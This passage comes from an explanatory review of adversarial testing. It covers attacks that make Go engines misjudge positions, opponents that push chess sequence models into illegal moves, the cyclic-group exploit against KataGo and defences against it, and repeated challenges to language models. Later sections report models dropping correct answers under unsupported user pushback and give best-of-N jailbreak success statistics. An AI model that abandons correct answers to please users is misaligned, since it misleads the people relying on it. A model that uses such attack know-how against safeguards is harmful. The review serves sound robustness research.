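| 50 | 58% | 76,426 | 68% | 89,512 |

These percentages are high partly because the search tries so many boards in each game. Suppose failures occur independently on one in 100,000 altered boards. A tester who samples 1,000 boards has about a 1% chance of finding one, but a search of all 600,000 finds at least one with probability 1 − e^(−6), or 99.8%. If the rate is one in a million, the full search still succeeds in 45% of games. On the same assumption, the 58% success rate at 50 visits implies about one failure per 700,000 boards. Real failures are probably less evenly spread, so this is only an illustration, but it shows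 that a search can find a failure in most games even when the engine is right on almost every board.

The value attack also needed 75 times as many queries at 50 visits as at 1, and each query took up to 50 times as much computation. The examiner's evaluations rose from 41 to 42,974 per game. The higher figure is more than half the number of boards KataGo evaluated, so the filter saved much less work than it had against a network alone.

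A short search made the policy attack easier, though. With 5 visits, the attack needed less than a fifth as many queries as with 1, and its success rate with one added stone rose from 84% to 100%. If the added stones make the network give the best move a tiny probability, a short search may never try that move. A longer search is more likely to reach it, and the success rate with one added stone fell to 79% at 25 visits and 21% at 50.

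The decline could well continue at higher settings. The team reports success rates only up to 50 visits, although one of its published examples is a policy attack that fooled an engine with 100. The team points out that some Go engines are already superhuman with 50 visits, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman only somewhere above that number. The table is therefore evidence that added search makes this attack harder, but it is weaker evidence that a fully superhuman KataGo would remain vulnerable.

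Comparisons between engines are less clear. Lan and colleagues also attacked the networks of four Go engines, run without look-ahead, using 99 games from five collections. KataGo was by far the strongest player, followed by Leela Zero (a Go engine, not the chess engine Leela), then ELF OpenGo and CGI, which were roughly equal. The table shows the average number of queries with up to two added stones.

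| Engine | Value attack | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 6,152 | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | 37,533 | 17,218 |
| ELF OpenGo | 11,108 | 16,387 |
| CGI | 40 | 16,495 |

The strongest engine was the hardest to trick into a bad move but the second easiest to trick into misjudging who was winning. Attacks in this comparison eventually succeeded at rates from 92% to 100%, so a tester who recorded only whether a violation existed would have seen little difference between the engines, even though the effort required varied almost a thousandfold in the value attack.

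### How obvious the mistakes are

The examiner is also an engine and can be wrong, so Lan and colleagues asked three amateur players to check 100 randomly chosen examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. The players also saw the tested engine's moves on the original and altered boards. They could identify its new move as a losing mistake every time when it played without look-ahead, but only 70% of the time when it searched ahead.

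This matters for supervision because it suggests that mistakes that survive a search are harder for people to recognise. An engine that looks ahead tends to avoid moves with an obvious refutation. For the other 30%, the evidence of a mistake comes mainly from a stronger engine, and someone supervising the strongest available model would have no stronger engine to consult.

The team found a similar weakness in NoGo, a board game with no human experts, using a conventional search program in place of the amateur players. The tested network had beaten this program in all 1,000 games. In half of 20 games, the team still found an altered position where the network made a serious mistake that the weaker program could verify. A verifier much weaker overall than a model can therefore still catch some of its errors if a search finds the right positions.

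### Whether such positions would arise in play

The two added moves come just before KataGo's turn, the first by KataGo and the second by its opponent. In the one-stone version, one of the two is a pass. KataGo must therefore have just wasted a turn, either by passing or by playing a useless stone. This is why Wang and colleagues objected, as mentioned earlier, that an attacker who could force this could also force KataGo to resign.

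The output of KataGo's network depends partly on the moves that led to a position. Lan and colleagues found that many policy attacks succeeded because the engines relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's policy over the original move history and a reordered one leading to the same board, the success rate of the policy attack without look-ahead fell from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. Some of the failures therefore depend on an implausible sequence of moves, but most remained after this change.

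The objection seems right about opponents, since Lan and colleagues say they could not systematically steer an engine into these positions. It is weaker for people who use KataGo to analyse games, because they can enter any legal position, including one where a player has wasted a move. But they would be unlikely to come across such a failure by accident if only one altered board in many thousands causes it. The study is good evidence that violations exist and that a search can find them, but poor evidence that KataGo would lose games because of them. Testing that would require an adversary that plays whole games and controls only its own moves.

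### Forcing illegal moves from chess-playing sequence models

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses an adversary that tries to make the other player break the rules rather than to win. The models it tests are small language models that see only the list of earlier moves, not the board. The study compares random and guided inputs, but it checks moves against the known rules rather than checking whether the model contradicts itself.

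The training data came from six collections of games, three made up of random legal moves and three played by people or strong engines. The researchers also varied the training method. The usual *next-move* method trains the model to predict the next move in the record, while the *all-moves* method trains it to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. They tried each method with and without the additional task of predicting where the pieces stand, but adding this task made little difference to the results.

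Each test started from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training data. An opponent limited to legal moves then played White, and succeeded if the model replied with an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. The random opponent picked its legal moves at random. The guided opponent picked the legal move after which the model gave the most total probability to illegal replies. The table compares how often each opponent succeeded with the share of the models' predicted moves that were legal in 10,000 unseen games of the kind they had trained on.

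| Training games | Method | Legal moves in unseen games | Random opponent succeeds | Guided opponent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | Next-move | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 500,000 random | All-moves | 95.39% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 2 million random | Next-move | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 2 million random | All-moves | 98.62% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | Next-move | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
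| 10 million random | All-moves | 99.85% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | Next-move | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 500,000 high-quality | All-moves | 96.71% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | Next-move | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | All-moves | 99.91% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| 16 million by people | Next-move | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |
| 16 million by people | All-moves | 99.98% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

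The model trained on 16 million human games with the next-move method was the hardest to make fail. It predicted illegal moves 0.15% of the time. If these errors were independent, it would make at least one in about 5% of games in which it played 35 moves, roughly one player's share of an average human game. Random opponents made it fail at twice that 5% rate, and guided opponents at almost ten times that rate.

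Legal-move accuracy predicted these results poorly. The all-moves model trained on the same human games had the highest accuracy, 99.98%, but failed in 91.4% of games against a random opponent. The likely reason is that random play, without any guidance, made the games long enough to expose a weakness. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting both sides, and many of the models suddenly became extremely unreliable beyond that point. Human games average about 70 moves, so the accuracy test rarely came near the limit. This model's games against the random opponent averaged about 140 moves, including the opening.

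More training data made the models more robust, regardless of the method used. A second set of models, with a different architecture based on LLaMA, showed broadly the same pattern and was somewhat less robust.

### When the gain from guidance is small

The researchers also tested a simpler guided opponent, which considers only the illegal reply to which the model assigns the highest probability. Against the next-move model trained on human games, this opponent succeeded from about 39% of the familiar openings. Starting from random moves instead raised its success rate, but raised the random opponent's by a larger factor.

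| Starting position | Random opponent | Simpler guided opponent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar opening | 10.7% | about 39% | 3.6 |
| After 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% | 2.7 |
| After 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% | 2.2 |
| After 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% | 1.7 |

The guidance did not get worse in the later rows. Random play already succeeded in almost half the games in the last row, so no opponent could have achieved a ratio much above 2.

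When the model varied its replies by sampling from its four most likely options at each step, the simpler guided opponent's success rate rose from about 39% to 65%, and the random opponent's rose from 11% to 25%. The guided opponent chooses each move after seeing the model's last reply, so varied replies don't stop it as they might stop a prepared sequence of moves.

Guided search can also do worse than random sampling. One opponent always played the move to which the model gave the lowest probability, expecting unfamiliar games to cause mistakes. Another used a decoder that reads the positions of the pieces from the model's internal state, and tried to maximize the decoder's error. From the familiar openings, each succeeded in only about 6 or 7% of games against this model, less often than the random opponent. The second opponent made the decoder's errors much larger, but the model's choice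 of moves depended very little on the information the decoder reads. By contrast, access to the legal classifier's internals helped because the weights directly affected its verdict.

Even a successful search does not always justify its extra computation. The simpler guided opponent used 10 to 20 times as much computation as opponents that run the model once per move, and the random opponent used even less than those. A tester could therefore play at least ten random games with the computation needed for one guided game. If every familiar opening were equally vulnerable, ten random games from each would produce a failure from about 68% of the openings, compared with 39% for one guided game. Openings surely differ, which would lower the 68% figure, and the researchers did not run this comparison. But when random play already succeeds in a tenth of games, repeating it may well find failures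 with less computation. The genetic algorithm is easier to justify, because each board it tested took no more of Leela's computation than a random one, and the severe violations it was designed to find appeared on only about one random board in 10,000.

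## Adversaries trained against superhuman Go engines

Unlike the attack with meaningless stones, the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained controls only its own moves and has to win whole games. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is far stronger than any human player.

### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary trains by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, called the victim, whereas KataGo trained by playing against itself. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo instead of to find what KataGo does badly.

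The adversary also looks ahead differently from KataGo, whose search treats the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does. The adversary's search works much like KataGo's on its own turns, but on the victim's turns it runs the victim's network and draws a move from the resulting policy. It therefore plans around the moves KataGo is likely to make, including the bad ones. The attacker needs a copy of KataGo that can be run on any position, but not access to the network's weights.

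This model of the victim leaves out KataGo's look-ahead. Including it would multiply the computation needed for the adversary's search by the number of visits KataGo uses, but an approximation may be enough. The team examined five games in which the adversary had a winning position against KataGo at a million visits, then made a mistake that lost it. Simulating only 100 of those million visits led the adversary to the right move in three of the five games, so the published win rates probably understate what an attacker could achieve.

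The adversary's network starts out random, and a random player would lose almost every game to KataGo. The adversary therefore trains against opponents that get stronger in stages, starting with a small, early version of KataGo that doesn't search. Once the adversary wins more than half its games, it moves on to a later version. After it reaches the strongest network, that network searches with 2 visits, then 4, and so on up to 131,072, and the adversary has to win 75% of its games to advance.

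A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first adversary the team trained this way got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used in its training. Training the adversary used only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. But it won only 15% when KataGo had 8 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. The team then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. They next trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it exploited a weakness that is much harder to remove.

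### The cyclic weakness

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group removes that group from the board.

The adversary first builds a small group that seems unlikely to survive. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed loop. The adversary then slowly encircles the loop from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one game the team analysed. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole loop, which usually decides the game. The team's Go expert thought that even a player with a few months' experience might have found a saving move.

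David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network judges a group by passing information about liberties from point to point. When a group forms a loop, this information can travel around it, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he adds that in many of these positions, editing the board to break the loop removes the misjudgement, even when the other tactically important features stay the same.

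The blind spot was known before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary, though they were unaware of it. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalls that it came to light in about 2020 or 2021 and that the engines Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo shared it. Wang and colleagues contributed a way to produce positions that expose it in nearly every game. Loops of this kind are very rare in normal play, so a tester who sampled positions from ordinary games would seldom see one.

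### Win rates, cost and transfer

The table shows how the cyclic adversary, playing with 600 visits, did against the strongest well-tested KataGo network of June 2022.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games in each of the last two rows, the margin of error is more than 10 percentage points either way, so the difference between them could be chance. The overall decline is real, but 10 million visits is not a practical defence, because KataGo then needs over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The team also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five.

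Extra search helped KataGo more against a less experienced adversary, which had trained only on victims with up to 256 visits. In ten decisive positions from that adversary's games, KataGo had chosen the wrong move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained adversary sets traps that KataGo must look further ahead to avoid. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, it captured the loop an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in the less experienced adversary's games. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but training an adversary against more search can partly offset this.

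Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by a single V100 processor). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10%. Much of the adversary's computation went to the late stages of training, when the victim had to search deeply in every game. A version with about half the training won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

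The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its search modeled human opponents as if they played like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much. KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary that beginners can beat, so the adversary's wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo and not from better play in general.

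Other engines share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, at settings where even the best human players almost never win. It won these games even though its search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough that a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack against several engines. The first win took thousands of GPU-days to find but further wins took very little effort, which is the clustering described in the section on mathematics.

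### Different versions have different weaknesses

The adversary that beats the June 2022 network also does well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but badly against a much earlier and smaller one. At the start of its own training, the adversary learned attacks against that early network, and those attacks did not work on the two later networks.

Pelrine's analysis of sample games suggests why. Without search, the early network misjudged liberties in many kinds of positions, and the adversary exploited these errors without a consistent pattern. Later networks made fewer such errors, so the adversary turned to trapping large groups with few liberties, and eventually to loops. The adversary's win rate against the early network then fell. That network didn't seem to recognize the new traps any better than later ones did, but when it was far ahead it played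 many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. As KataGo improved, it lost this habit and the protection that came with it.

Adversaries also specialise against particular networks. Wang and colleagues later trained their adversary further to beat a newer KataGo network, and its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. An old attack failing on a new model is therefore weak evidence that the new model is safe, and a tester has to search again for attacks that work on it.

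### The collapse in confidence as a consistency violation

In most games it loses to the adversary, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the loop.

Suppose KataGo's estimated chance of winning drops from 99% to 5% between one of its turns and the next. Either one of the two estimates is badly wrong, or the move that KataGo played between them was a mistake. To see why, let V be the correct value of a position for KataGo, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The best available move leaves V unchanged, and the adversary's reply can't lower V, because V already assumes the best reply. So V never falls as long as KataGo plays the best move, but on this scale KataGo's estimate fell from 0.98 to −0.90.

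This is close to a failure of the recommended-move check from the chess tests, except that the adversary's reply comes between the two evaluations. KataGo fails that check if its estimate collapses before the reply. If the estimate collapses only afterwards, KataGo passes the check but breaks a related rule, that an opponent's move can never worsen the correct evaluation. The recommended-move check applies only when KataGo plays the move it rates best, which it doesn't always do because it chooses moves with some randomness.

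A slower collapse would still produce a severe violation. If the estimate falls by 1.88 over three turns, it must change by 0.63 or more in at least one of them. In the chess tests, Leela's evaluation very rarely changed by that much. In some of KataGo's lost games, the estimate swings up and down several times before it settles on a loss, which adds more violations.

These violations come too late to save the game, because KataGo usually makes its decisive mistake several moves before the capture. Until the estimate collapses, each evaluation is consistent with the one before it, but all of them are wrong. A supervisor who ran the check at every move would see no violation until KataGo had already lost. The check is still useful for finding the error in a finished game.

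A check based on breaking the loop can expose the error earlier. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone in the loop. This changed the score by at most one point and left the winner and the best next moves the same, but it greatly changed the evaluations of many KataGo networks. Tseng and colleagues built a similar pair of positions on an 11-by-11 board for a different engine. Black is winning in both. With 512 visits, the engine gave White an average winning chance of 80% when the loop was complete and 2% when it was broken. With 2,048 visits, White's chance with the complete loop fell to 6.5%, so more search nearly removed this violation. As with the meaningless stones, no rule guarantees that the edit doesn't matter, so a Go expert has to confirm that it doesn't.

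Unlike a contradiction, a loss can be identified without comparing KataGo's answers with one another, because the rules of Go decide who won. A loss also shows that an opponent can cause the error in actual play, which a contradiction between two edited boards does not show. But a loss is not in itself a consistency violation, because an engine that loses to a stronger player may have evaluated every position consistently and correctly from its first mistake onwards. The adversary's win rate is also not a violation rate, since the adversary steered the games.

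### Attacks on defended networks

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with cyclic groups, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

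Tseng and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tried two further defences. In the table, the number of visits for each win rate is in brackets. The training figures include the computation that each adversary inherited from earlier ones.

| Victim | Attack | Win rate, fewer visits | Win rate, more visits | Adversary's training, GPU-days | Share of victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
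| June 2022 network | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096) | 72% (10 million) | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 network | Cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 17.5% (100,000) | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 91% (512) | fades above 1,024 | 1,865 | 6% |
| December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 network | Large cyclic | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) | 7,337 | 26% |
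| Nine rounds of defence | "Atari" cyclic | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) | 1,401 | 5% |
| Nine rounds of defence | "Stalling" cyclic | 91% (512) | 5% (4,096) | 2,434 | 9% |
| Transformer engine | Cyclic | – | 78% (65,536) | 2,632 | 467% |

The gift attack relies on the rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than on a loop. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then has to take one back. The rule forbids that move, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under the rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

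In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But after Tseng and colleagues trained an older adversary for only 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of games against the May network by building a larger, oblong loop. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

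In each of the nine rounds of defence, the victim trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the improved victim. With at least 16 visits, each victim typically beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. The attacks differed in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop the others, but the networks did not generalise this way.

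Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer engine to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, and this fits Wu's explanation of why loops confuse it. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The transformer engine trained through self-play until it reached about the level of the best human players, but a cyclic adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. The adversary's total training was nearly five times the engine's, because the engine had trained only briefly. Adapting the adversary to this engine took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the engine.

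As this engine improved, it also lost more often to the original KataGo adversary. A small convolutional engine trained for comparison showed the same pattern. This may be partly because, as an engine gets stronger, its play comes to resemble that of the strong network the adversary had trained to beat.

### Persistent weakness and rising cost

Tseng and colleagues emphasise that every engine they tested lost to some new adversary, usually one that needed much less training than its victim. But their summary, *Beyond the Board*, says that new attacks on the defended KataGo take more training than attacks on the undefended one. If the training required kept increasing, exploits might still exist but take too much compute to find. Wang and colleagues thought this was plausible if an engine received much more adversarial training.

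At first, the May 2023 network seemed harder to exploit. The original adversary, trained from scratch, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days and 94% after 1,206. Against the May 2023 network, an already skilled adversary reached only 47% after another 1,155 GPU-days, and a rough extrapolation suggested that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days.

This trend did not continue. The May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, but the adversary reached a 75% win rate against it with a quarter as much additional computation. The same adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, without having trained against it. An adversary trained for 1,098 GPU-days against networks of that period won only 27%. Tseng and colleagues think the slower adversary had a poor training schedule and happened to settle on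 a narrow form of the attack. The computation measured for an attack is therefore only an upper limit on what a better attacker would need.

An adversary's progress in training is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari and stalling adversaries stopped improving at higher visit counts even though the victim was still vulnerable, since the ninth-round adversary beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

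The evidence that attacks are taking more compute is better when the victim searches deeply. The original adversary won 72% of games against the undefended network at 10 million visits, while the best attack on the May 2024 network won 56% at 65,536. Every attack that kept working against a defended KataGo at high visits also built on an adversary that could already beat a strong network. The gift and atari adversaries started from a much earlier version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and both became less effective at high visits. The figure of 293 GPU-days therefore applies to an attacker who already has a good adversary. Nobody has measured how much compute it takes to beat a defended network at high visits from scratch.

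Even so, extra search is a less efficient defence against these attacks than in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues gave KataGo increasing numbers of visits against a copy of itself with a fixed number, and found that it needed more visits to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome the copy. The adversaries' own search doesn't fully explain KataGo's losses, because the gift, atari and stalling adversaries won between 13% and 29% of games against victims with 512 visits even without searching.

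How long attacks keep working may depend on how many separate weaknesses the engines have. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that the gift and atari attacks hide the danger just beyond the reach of KataGo's search. Wu replied that the atari attack and the one on the transformer are both still cyclic attacks. By this account, nearly all the successful attacks exploit one large family of positions. Loops vary in size, the space they enclose and the fighting around them, so a network trained on some variants can easily remain vulnerable to others. But a network that learned to judge loops in general would stop most of the known attacks, and finding a new one could then become much harder.

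Neither the cyclic nor the gift attack won on boards smaller than 11 by 11. On an 8-by-8 board, KataGo has already learned most of the best openings, and Wu considers the game tentatively solved, although not rigorously. This fits Leela's faultless play in three-piece endgames.

There is therefore strong evidence that exploitable weaknesses survived large improvements in KataGo, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are getting steadily harder to find. The evidence also stops in 2024. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, credits the design with stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. There appear to be no published adversarial tests of any KataGo network released after May 2024, including these transformers. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat is only a rough guide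 to how they would perform, because it had about 1% of the training of the May 2024 network and its training games did not include Wu's cyclic positions.

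## Repeated and adaptive questioning of language models

In most of the tests described so far, researchers asked a language model each question once, or a few times in different words. But users can keep challenging an answer, and an attacker can make thousands of attempts and learn from each one.

### Challenging a correct answer

A model that answers a factual question correctly should not change its answer when the user objects without offering any evidence. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, tested this on nine language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with 700 multiple-choice questions. They kept the conversations that began with a correct answer and challenged the model up to eight times in each, for instance by asking whether it was sure or by proposing a wrong answer.

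They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here the event is the model's first wrong answer, and time is the number of challenges. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the model first goes wrong at challenge t, given that it has been right until then. The share of conversations still free of errors after t challenges is

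S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t)).

With a constant hazard of 10% per challenge, a model keeps its correct answer through all eight challenges in 43% of conversations. A model that abandoned its answer at the first challenge in 57% of conversations, and never did so later, would have the same final rate, but its users would see the errors much sooner. If a model is still correct after the eighth challenge, the analysis records only that it lasted at least that long, because it might still abandon its answer at a ninth.

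In a test set of 140 conversations, the models went wrong in 88 (63%), on average at about the sixth challenge. Li and colleagues also built a monitor that estimates, at each turn, the chance of an error within the next two challenges. It raised an alert before the error in 76% of the failed conversations, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of the others. By these figures, about 87% of conversations with an alert failed, compared with about 33% of those without one. The monitor ran on recorded conversations, so nobody has tested whether acting on its alerts would prevent errors.

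The strongest warning sign was an abrupt change in content from one user message to the next. Change that accumulated over a conversation seemed to protect the model, which the researchers take as a sign that models adapt. This interpretation is doubtful because conversations that survive longer will tend to accumulate more change. It also conflicts with the paper's description of its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change. That group lasted a median of 4.2 challenges, compared with nearly eight for the low-risk group.

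In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), the same team tested nine reasoning models with eight such challenges in random order. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct under challenge, average | Correct answers lost at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 4.8% |
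| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52.3% |

Much of the instability does not show up in average accuracy under challenge. GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time but abandoned 13% of its correct answers at least once. In 55% of the conversations with an error, the model went wrong for one or more turns and then returned to the right answer, so a tester who read only the last reply would have missed the error.

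Eight of the nine models did significantly better than the older GPT-4o on a score that penalises early errors most. But accuracy predicted stability poorly within this group. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy and lost the most correct answers. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 each lost correct answers more than twice as often as their predecessors, GPT-5.1 and Grok-3.

The model's confidence only weakly predicted which answers it would abandon. Confidence, measured as the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, averaged 93.5% and had almost no correlation with correctness. The model abandoned 9.3% of the answers in the least confident third, compared with 6.2% in the most confident third.

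The models ran with their default random sampling, so some of these changes may be due to chance rather than the challenge. On the other hand, the challenges came from a fixed list and did not depend on the model's replies. A questioner who adapted to those replies might cause more changes.

### Three models with the same average

Eight challenges are few compared with what an automated attacker can try. Most research on larger numbers of attempts studies *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to break its safety rules, rather than contradictions. The statistics of repeated attempts also apply to consistency checks, because they require only that each attempt either succeeds or fails. But the rates measured for jailbreaks can't be used for contradictions, because developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and because whether a response breaks the rules depends on what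 the rules say and who judges it, whereas a contradiction proves an error by itself.

The two kinds of failure overlap. If a model refuses a request and then answers another that asks for exactly the same thing, it has also failed a paraphrase check. But if the reworded request asks for something the rules allow, answering it is neither a breach nor a contradiction.

The formula used earlier for the chance of detecting a violation assumes that every test has the same chance of failing. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead give each input its own failure probability θ. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

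θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1),

and whose mean is α/(α + β). When α is well below 1, most inputs have probabilities very close to zero and a few have much higher ones.

An input survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying the density by this factor replaces β with β + N and leaves the form of the density unchanged, so the average over all inputs has an exact formula:

share that never failed = Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)).

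Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is 1, the formula reduces to β/(β + N). With β = 99 and N = 1,000, that is 99/1,099, or 9%.

The table compares three models, each with an average failure rate of 1%. It shows the share of inputs that have never failed.

| Attempts on each input | Every input at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
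| 10 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 1% | 50% |

A tester who tries each input once can't distinguish these models, and one who tries each input ten times barely can. After 1,000 attempts per input, the first model has failed at least once on practically every input, but the third has failed on just over a third of them. On half of the inputs, the third model fails less than once in about 16,000 attempts.

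The third model's failure rate also averages 1%, so a few of its inputs must fail often. The worst input in 1,000 fails about 30% of the time in the third model, about 7% in the second and 1% in the first. The third model would usually be the hardest to attack for someone who needs a failure on one particular input, but the easiest for someone who can use any input and knows how to find the worst one.

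If the attacker instead picks a new random input for each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is 1 − 0.99^N for all three models. The average failure rate is enough to calculate the risk in that case, but not when someone repeats the same input or searches for the one most likely to fail. The same applies to the paraphrase mismatch rates reported earlier, which are also averages over questions that differ in how easily they fail.

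### How well the fitted law extrapolates

For large N, the share of inputs that survive N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α). Making ten times as many attempts reduces this share by a factor of ten if α is 1, but only by about a fifth if α is 0.1. Feng and colleagues use this to predict the share that would survive N attempts from a smaller number, n. They make n attempts on each input, estimate α from the number of failures on each, and multiply the share that survived by (n/N)^α. For example, if 20% of inputs have survived 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 6% should survive 1,000.

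They tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judging models, for 12 combinations in total. Each combination included 10,000 attempts per request, so they knew the true result. From only 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

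A simpler method, which assumes each request will keep succeeding at its observed rate, was off by 12 points on average. It fails because it estimates a zero chance of success for a request that has never succeeded in 100 attempts, however many more attempts the attacker makes.

The fitted law still underestimated the risk in nine of the 12 combinations. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

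The results also include a real case in which averages ranked two attack methods wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the two judges, the fitted distributions imply that one method succeeds on about 27% of first attempts and the other on about 15%. The second method overtook the first by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the first.

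The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Where it fit poorly, more requests than it predicted succeeded almost always or almost never. The basic law implies that every input will eventually fail. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which some inputs never do, so the share of failures levels off below 100%. The law is useful for predicting how many inputs will fail over the next tenfold increase in attempts, but like any method based on random sampling, it can't show whether the remaining inputs would ever fail.

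### Forecasting the worst input

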